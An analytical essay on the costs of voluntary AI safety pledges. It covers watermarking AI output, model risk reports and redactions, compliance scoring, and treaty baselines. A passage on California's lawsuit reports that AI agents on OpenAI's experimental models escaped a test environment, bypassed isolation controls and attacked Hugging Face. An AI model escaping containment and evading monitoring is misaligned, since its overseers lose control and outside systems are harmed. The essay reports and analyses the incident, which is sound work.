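This is good evidence that watermarking text need not reduce its quality much or require much extra computing. But a rating shows only whether a user liked an answer. A student could give an essay a thumbs-up and still switch to another chatbot after learning that a teacher can detect the watermark, and the experiment would not have recorded the switch.

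### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had asked its users about watermarking. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of staff torn between transparency and wanting to attract and keep users. One person familiar with the project said it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The method was reportedly 99.9 percent effective.

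The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted the newspaper's passage on two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Develops Technology Detecting 99% of Plagiarism in ChatGPT Writings* reported that a third of users might stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI introduced the technology. This leaves out the condition about a rival and changes using ChatGPT less to not using it at all. The same article says that OpenAI's tests in early 2024 found no harm to the quality of ChatGPT's writing, which agrees with Google's result.

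Quality and computing are largely ruled out as sources of a large cost, so the most likely source is competition. Willison concluded that marking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat could use another company's model. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue, spread evenly among its users, and 30 percent of them cut their spending by a fifth because it marks its text. The company would lose $600 million a year. If all its large rivals also marked their text, and only a tenth of those users bothered to find an unmarked model, it would lose $60 million.

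The survey is weaker evidence than these calculations make it look. People often say they will leave a service and then stay, and the survey did not measure how much less respondents would use ChatGPT. It also did not cover what they would do if every company watermarked its text, so the second half of the illustration is based only on reasoning.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. In an update on the day of the newspaper report, the company said its method withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between every word and then deleting it. It also feared that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. It had put images and sound first because they were widely thought riskier. These reasons are plausible, and they would apply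 even if OpenAI had no competitors.

Google's conduct is also evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument. It watermarked Gemini's text in 2024 even though OpenAI, its largest rival, did not watermark its own. Gemini's users had little reason to leave, possibly because detecting the watermark requires Google's key and few teachers and employers could check a text. The burden of watermarking may therefore depend on who can detect the watermarks as well as on which other companies apply them.

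OpenAI's actions in 2026 fit the competition argument better. On October 5, after the European Union required marks in text, OpenAI announced a watermark, which its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system, called textGrain, covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, while developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can choose whether to use it. If engineering had been the main obstacle, OpenAI would have had little reason to stop at the EU's borders once it had built the system. Competition could explain the limit, because OpenAI's rivals have the same duty within the EU. But a company that doubts the technology would also limit it to places where the law requires it, and OpenAI still describes text watermarking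 as an early technology with significant limitations.

The new watermark is also less reliable than the one in the 2024 reports. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages when OpenAI sets it to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduces that to 17 percent. The older figure of 99.9 percent may refer to longer texts or a different method. Newer models may also leave less room for a watermark because more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, as Dathathri and colleagues note.

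A weak watermark probably costs OpenAI less. Users who can escape detection by rewriting every fourth word have less reason to move to a competitor, as do students whose teachers can't use the detector, which OpenAI is opening to researchers first. The easy evasion and limited access also make the watermark less useful to everyone else. If the White House commitment had covered text, a watermark like this might have satisfied its wording at a small fraction of the cost that OpenAI's survey suggested, depending on how strictly one reads "robust".

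### Which image generators mark their output

The commitment does cover images, and Rijsbosch and colleagues checked how commonly image generators mark them. They chose 50 widely used generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They asked each for at least two pictures, including one of a PhD student and an obvious fake of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and searched the files for metadata, hidden watermarks and digital fingerprints.

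Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38 percent, used some machine-readable mark, and five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that run their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the 40 others. The most common mark was metadata, which 12 systems used, six of them with no other mark. Only eight systems had an invisible watermark. The researchers could have missed undisclosed marks, and the way they saved images from some systems without a download button may have removed metadata.

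The study did not compare signatories of the White House commitments with non-signatories, but the ten companies with their own models allow a rough comparison. Four of them, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, had signed, and all four marked their images. Of the six that had not signed, four also marked theirs: Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI. Since two-thirds of the non-signatories marked their images, the signatories would probably have done much of this without the pledge. The pledge may have had more effect on the quality of the marking. The three systems that relied on ordinary metadata all belonged to non-signatories, while the signatories used signed metadata or invisible watermarks. Ten companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and signatories tend to be larger and richer, which could also explain the differences.

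Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that some companies have reason to mark AI-generated images even without a pledge. Many companies that mark images also run social networks or search engines, and marks help them keep AI-generated images out of their feeds and training data. Training models on AI output can make them worse. For such a company, the effective cost of the pledge may be close to zero or even negative, since its competitors agree to mark their images too.

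Only nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on the picture, and in five of the nine the user could remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. A company can charge for removing a label only if customers dislike it, so these charges are firmer evidence of what users want than a survey. The White House signatories committed to mechanisms that let users "understand" that content is AI-generated, but they can meet that commitment with invisible watermarks, which users need a detector to find. This let the signatories avoid the kind of mark that customers would most resent.

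### How marks disappear after a company has complied

The commitment covers what a company develops and deploys, but not what others do with the files. A company can therefore mark every picture it generates and fully keep its promise, even if most people who see the pictures never encounter a mark.

This can happen in apps built on another company's model. Stability AI marked images in its own product and included a watermark in the open-source code for its models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find that watermark in many of the apps that used them. On Hugging Face, only two of ten systems had any mark. An app's maker may turn the watermark off, fail to turn it on, or process the image in a way that destroys it, while the model's developer can still point to its own marked product.

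Social networks also often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, though their study took images directly from the generators and did not test whether metadata survives posting. If half of all generators attach metadata and platforms remove it from 90 percent of uploads, only 5 percent of generated images on those platforms still have it. Getting every generator to attach metadata would raise that share to 10 percent, while persuading the platforms to keep it would raise the share to 50 percent.

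OpenAI has dealt with this by adding a second mark to its images, which had carried C2PA metadata since 2024. In May 2026 it began to add SynthID, an invisible watermark licensed through a partnership with Google, because such a watermark can survive a screenshot. In July it extended SynthID to audio. It also released a public tool that checks for both marks. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since someone may have removed them. Amazon told the Brennan Center that its image generator combines invisible watermarks with C2PA metadata. These steps go beyond the cheapest way to comply. Sharing one watermark also saves each company the cost of inventing its own.

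### When marking became law

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and the law takes the cost of marking into account. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

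Information Age reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the new rules by August, with an exception for very short texts, and that Claude's text watermark would be a version of SynthID. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) described large developers adding text watermarks and signed metadata in response. Before that, in three years of voluntary commitments, Google was the only one of the five known to watermark its chatbot's text at scale.

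California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the White House commitment because it covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires developers of systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool. Developers who license their systems must require licensees to keep the disclosures working. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to August 2, 2026. The amendment also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but only from January 1, 2027, so social networks in California could still legally strip it in late 2026.

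Where these laws require the same marks as the older pledge, the pledge no longer adds to a company's costs, even if the company would never have marked its images by choice. Suppose marking costs such a company $10 million a year, and 60 percent of that expense arises in places where the law does not require marks. If the company could otherwise skip marking in those places, the pledge still costs it $6 million a year. Wang and colleagues note that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

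The law also lowers the cost of marking itself, because customers who leave one large company in search of unmarked output will find that the others have to mark theirs too. This only partly protects companies, since anyone can run an open model at home without a watermark, and enforcement will be difficult. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only three of the 40 app and website providers whose location they examined were based in the EU. They also warned that visible labels could drive users to providers who ignore the law.

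Outside the EU, a company that voluntarily marks its AI-generated text still risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Neither the White House commitment nor California's law covers text.

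## Publishing assessments of what models can do

A published safety report doesn't change the product, so it can't drive customers away as a watermark might. If a developer has already tested its model, a promise to publish the results may require only writing them up. The burden is greater if the report must be ready by launch day or if its contents would help rivals. A published report can also become evidence in a lawsuit.

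The White House signatories promised in 2023 to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. They also promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, took part in the testing, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

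Companies usually keep these promises by publishing a system card, also called a model card, which describes how they built and tested a model. A thorough card reports capability assessments, or tests of what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking. It also covers the safeguards, the model's known weaknesses, any outside testers' findings, and why the developer considers the model safe enough to release.

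### How little the promise requires

Neither pledge specifies which tests a developer must run, how much detail it must publish, or how many days it has to publish. A developer that skips a test has no bad result to report. Even a conscientious developer has wide discretion, because the science of testing is still immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that no settled methods exist for measuring whether advanced systems might try to undermine human control. She added that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute.

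In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research, based partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. Anthropic had promised to publish an assessment and did so, but METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and other problems.

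The promise also gives companies a reason to publish a report with little detail. Suppose a full report costs $500,000 to write and gives rivals information worth $30 million. Publishing nothing would cost the company $20 million in lost trust, because everyone would notice, while a six-page summary would draw criticism worth $2 million. A company that looks only at these figures will publish the summary. When nobody has specified a length, critics find it much harder to prove that a document is too short than to prove that it is missing.

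### Three disputes in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, but said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". In May the company said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June.

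In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model. A spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

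Much of this dispute depends on when deployment begins. Google had labeled the March version a preview. The card was three weeks late if deployment begins when the public can use a model, but early if it begins when the developer declares a version final. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the first definition, set a timeline for future reports, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Their definition better fits the purpose of the pledge, because a dangerous capability is as dangerous in a public preview as in a final release. Waiting for the final results would be easier to justify if the preview were a small trial with selected testers.

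Meta's card for Llama 4, its leading model that spring, was about as brief as Google's first one, and AI safety researchers criticized it too. Nolan reported no defence from Meta, which could have pointed out that anyone could download and test Llama 4, unlike Gemini. But outside tests don't show what Meta knew before release, and Meta could not have recalled the downloaded copies if those tests had found a danger.

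OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This defence is strong under the 2023 White House text, which covers only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. It is also reasonable in substance, because a model that can do less than its predecessors usually adds less risk. However, a weaker model can still create new risks if it is cheaper, reaches more people or has different safeguards. OpenAI also made the judgment itself, and without a report outsiders had little to check it against.

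Google would have had trouble using OpenAI's argument because it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than competing models. To exempt a model from reporting, a developer has to give up some of its best marketing claims, which limits how often companies can use the exemption for their leading products.

Delaying a launch until the report is ready can cost a company far more than writing a longer report. In the invented preview pledge, a delayed launch cost $15 million a day. At that rate, holding Gemini 2.5 Pro back for three weeks until its model card was ready would have cost $315 million, compared with perhaps $1 million for writing a much longer card. A company that wrote its card while the last tests were running would lose only a few days, or none. A rule requiring the report by launch is therefore expensive mainly for companies that are in a hurry or get a surprising result late.

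### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the clearest example of one that could help rivals. METR had spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The staff time and computing therefore cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue.

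Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on what was missing. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

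The published conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

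Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference arose because the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

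A reader can examine the benchmark figures, but not most of the evidence that METR found more persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration from continuing. That analysis bears directly on how dangerous the trend is, but a competitor could also use it to learn which obstacles Anthropic had and had not met.

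Anthropic must have known that redacting so much evidence would bring criticism, but it did so anyway. It therefore expected K, the cost of full publication, to exceed the cost of being seen to withhold evidence, though its choice doesn't show how large either cost was in dollars.

### What the August report left out

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"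 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy sets its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible as a summary of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty and therefore the possibility that Anthropic's additional duties already applied.

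Anthropic soon had to address the same threshold for investors. In early November it wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In an amended filing of November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The August report may still have been right when it was published, because the company had newer models and more data by November. American law can make a company liable to investors for material misstatements in such a filing, while no comparable rule protects ordinary readers of a voluntary risk report. Anyone can compare the two documents, so a vague sentence in a safety report becomes riskier for a company after it goes public.

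### California's transparency law

Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues observed, but California had made part of the promise to publish legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among the main duties that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The act also protects employees who raise concerns.

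The act defines both of the words that caused trouble in 2025. As ZwillGen explains, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how it ranks against others. OpenAI therefore could not exempt a model like GPT-4.1 by pointing to a better one. It would have to show that it trained the model with no more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has not published how many it used.

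California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. A public preview would normally count as deployment, so Google could not have waited three weeks to publish its report. But the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a company might argue that its preview falls under this exclusion. That argument would be weak for a product that millions of people use for everyday work.

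Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. These are the items the lawmakers had found missing from Google's card. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

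The act still lets developers choose their tests, and it permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act leaves out many of the stricter duties in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, which implies that transparency alone is not enough.

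The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a late safety test threatened to delay a launch by three weeks, at a cost of $15 million a day, a company that considered only the fine would launch on time and pay it. The law probably affects companies more through the attention a violation would attract from regulators, customers and investors, who could no longer treat a missing report as a matter of interpretation.

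As with watermarks, the cost of a report that the law requires no longer counts as a cost of the older pledges. Only the cost of publishing more than the law requires still counts, and that probably includes METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's safety statements in court

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices and its public statements about them. The case centers on a July attack in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and targeted the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on September 30 and said then that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

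The case does not appear to depend on SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions. This may be partly because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model qualifies if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer qualifies if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that only damages computer systems could meet neither condition.

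A large part of Bonta's case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls these statements misleading. He argues that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and that, by its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

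These are allegations, and OpenAI had acknowledged the July attack. In an August 26 report, it said that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. It also said that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected customer data or its products. The difference between 27 and 80 could also reflect how serious an incident had to be before OpenAI disclosed it, though the company would then need to explain what threshold it used.

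The possible penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million customers who relied on a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to give up related profits.

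The case shows why lawyers may want a safety report to be vague. A court can check a claim of constant monitoring against a company's logs, but it can't easily test a statement that the company takes safety seriously. OpenAI would have had less legal exposure if it had promised less. Accurate reports carry much less of this risk, so it falls mainly on companies that publish specific claims without checking them or disclose only part of what they know. SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to say nothing, but it doesn't stop them from writing cautiously.

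### Security or evasion

Developers have good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could show a reader which steps to ask about, and attackers could copy a jailbreak from a report before the developer blocks it. The Seoul text lets developers withhold information that poses such risks, as well as some commercial secrets.

Security concerns do not explain the short model cards of 2025 very well. The names of outside testers would be little use to an attacker, and Google disclosed that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 after first refusing to confirm it. Security concerns also don't explain why a report that was fit to publish in June could not be published in March. Unfinished tests might explain the delay, but that would mean the public was using the model before testing was complete.

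METR's redacted evidence is a harder case because Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it. White's (2026) letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, described the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and capable of accelerating other developers. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. But Anthropic would also benefit from the secrecy if it cared only about staying ahead.

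Anthropic's earlier conduct offers some evidence against simple evasion. METR was able to publish unfavorable conclusions, including that the February report was inadequate and that the August one may have missed a threshold. Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed METR's October 2026 review on misaligned behavior by its models, but it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). However, that review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained less that a rival could use. This suggests that Anthropic mainly withholds information useful to rivals rather than criticism, though the hidden evidence could still be worse than the published conclusions.

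An evaluator who has seen both versions can test this more directly. METR received unredacted and redacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), and its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 also covered the redactions (METR, 2026). But access alone is not enough. The February report on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR stated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence.

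A better test would record whether each removed passage made the company look better or worse. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 redactions in a report whose findings are half favorable and half unfavorable. If the company chose them only for their value to rivals, and that value was unrelated to whether a finding was favorable, about ten should be unfavorable. There is only about a one in 5,000 chance that 18 or more would be unfavorable, so that result would be strong evidence of evasion. Later publication could also help separate the motives. Technical secrets lose their value as rivals catch up, so a company that fears only competition should be willing to publish the missing parts a year or two later.

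Stricter rules on redaction could backfire. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepted them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might not have allowed the assessment, and the public would have only the company's own account. Redaction still has considerable drawbacks. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and outside researchers can't improve a method or correct an error in evidence they never see.

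Disclosing assessments confidentially to officials would avoid most of this conflict, because officials don't compete with the developer. If a company refuses even that, fear of rivals becomes a weaker explanation, although leaks remain possible. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company facing a lawsuit has other reasons to withhold documents, so this is weak evidence of why OpenAI publishes little.

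On December 4, White, replying for Anthropic, declined to give the British committee the unredacted METR report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that an argument against publishing the report did not justify refusing to share it confidentially, and asked for a private copy by December 11.

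## Inferring cost from what signatories did

Company reports are also the main public evidence of whether the signatories kept their other promises. An observer who knew how a pledge changed a company's behavior could estimate the pledge's cost without relying on its wording. But it is much easier to find out what a company did after signing than what it would have done if it hadn't signed.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

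The most thorough study of conduct under the White House commitments of July 2023 is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator, and zero if the researchers found no document or an inadequate one. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They also did not test products directly, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues tested image generators.

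Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the agreement was moderate. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers said the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a core source of the disagreement.

| Signed | Scores in percent | Average |
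|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

These scores are from the published paper, which gives the overall average as 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results, but the company scores it lists average 52.5 percent. The difference comes from Palantir and Scale AI, which score 47 and 40 percent in the complete table of the longer version.

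| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

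The figure for weight security is also inconsistent. It is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section, and Palantir again accounts for the difference. Palantir is among 11 companies listed with zero in the text but has full marks in the complete table. The 17 percent figure fits the rest of the text better, since the researchers also wrote that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic documented an insider program.

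Commitments with more indicators count more toward the overall scores. Public reporting is worth seven points, while rewards for reporting flaws are worth only two. If every commitment counted equally, the average score would fall to 49 percent.

### Why the scores do not measure cost

The scores measure only companies' documented compliance with their promises, so a company can score high even when the effective cost is low. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have to describe anyway to sell them. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute.

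The 92 percent average for marking AI-generated content includes eight companies, of the 16 scored, that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. All eight received full credit on the four indicators, which added 13 percentage points to their overall scores. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, still the highest result for any commitment.

Some points may reflect promises other than the 2023 White House pledge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they earned it for testing agreements they signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, more than a year after the pledge. If they would have signed those agreements without the pledge, the cost of sharing the information should be attributed to the agreements.

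Low scores are also hard to interpret. Companies may score badly on protecting model weights because it is expensive. Anthropic narrowed the insider threats covered by its own security standard in May 2025, which suggests that it found full protection costly. But Wang and colleagues also noted that some signatories have few weights to protect because they largely do not develop models, and that publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves. A company could score zero despite spending $100 million on protecting its weights if it disclosed nothing about that work.

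Secrecy can't explain the low score for rewarding people who report flaws, because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero. One of them, Salesforce, ran a reward program but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems, and adding a sentence to its website saying so might have earned it a point at almost no expense.

The indicator on helping citizens understand AI is the clearest case of a low score without a high cost. No company met it, although a free online course would cost a large developer very little. If low scores indicated high cost, this promise would be the most expensive of the 30.

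A point also may not reflect a company's other conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues consistently gave credit for a helpful step whatever else the company did, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how much the company gave up.

### Three ways to estimate a baseline

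Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their actions six months after pledging, partly to clarify whether they had changed anything. Without such reports, an outsider can compare a company's actions with its practice when it signed or with its earlier trend, the two baselines that Downs and colleagues suggested, or with the actions of companies that signed later or never.

The three methods can give very different answers. Suppose a company's yearly spending on outside testing doubled from $1 million to $2 million before it signed a pledge and reached $5 million in the year after. The pledge cost $3 million if the baseline is the spending just before signing, and $1 million if spending would have doubled again without the pledge. If similar companies that never signed raised their spending by 75 percent, the baseline is $3.5 million and the cost is $1.5 million.

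Comparing signatories with non-signatories removes the effect of changes that affect all companies, such as cheaper testing tools or a public scandal. It assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the pledge. That assumption fails if companies sign because they already plan to do more. The comparison also fails if non-signatories copy the signatories, because it then understates the pledge's effect.

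The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether each country cut its CFC emissions in the late 1980s by about as much as it would have if it considered only its own interest and took other countries' cuts as given. If so, richer countries should have cut more, because they are willing to pay more for a healthy atmosphere, and the pattern of cuts fitted this prediction. In a related analysis, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation. They concluded that the treaty had written down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

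Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that much of the emissions data was estimated because real figures were missing. The estimates showed larger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations, and the estimation method seemed to produce part of the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had these same data and must have acted on them. The reply is reasonable if the question is what governments believed when they negotiated, but the later figures reported to the United Nations are a better measure of how far countries had actually cut their emissions before the treaty.

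*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) used a different method to study the same treaty. It compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation, and found that the protocol did have an effect. The claim that the protocol only recorded what countries would have done anyway is therefore plausible but disputed.

In the SALT arms agreements, the baseline was the two sides' own weapons programs. According to Downs and colleagues, the first agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II let the number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and both sides' projected programs.

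Existing plans are better evidence than a trend because they record what a party meant to do. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be a safety budget that it approved before it heard of the pledge. But a government that expects negotiations may inflate its plans to have something to give up, and a company may delay announcing a safety project until it can present it as the result of a pledge. A limit that matches today's plans can also start to constrain the party later if it would otherwise have expanded those plans.

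The date from which change is measured can decide the result. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change measured cuts in emissions from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. As *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out, Russia had therefore achieved huge reductions before it took any action on climate. If an AI pledge measured change from 2022, when few companies had chatbots to test, almost any later testing program would look like a large change.

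### Outside red-teaming before and after July 2023

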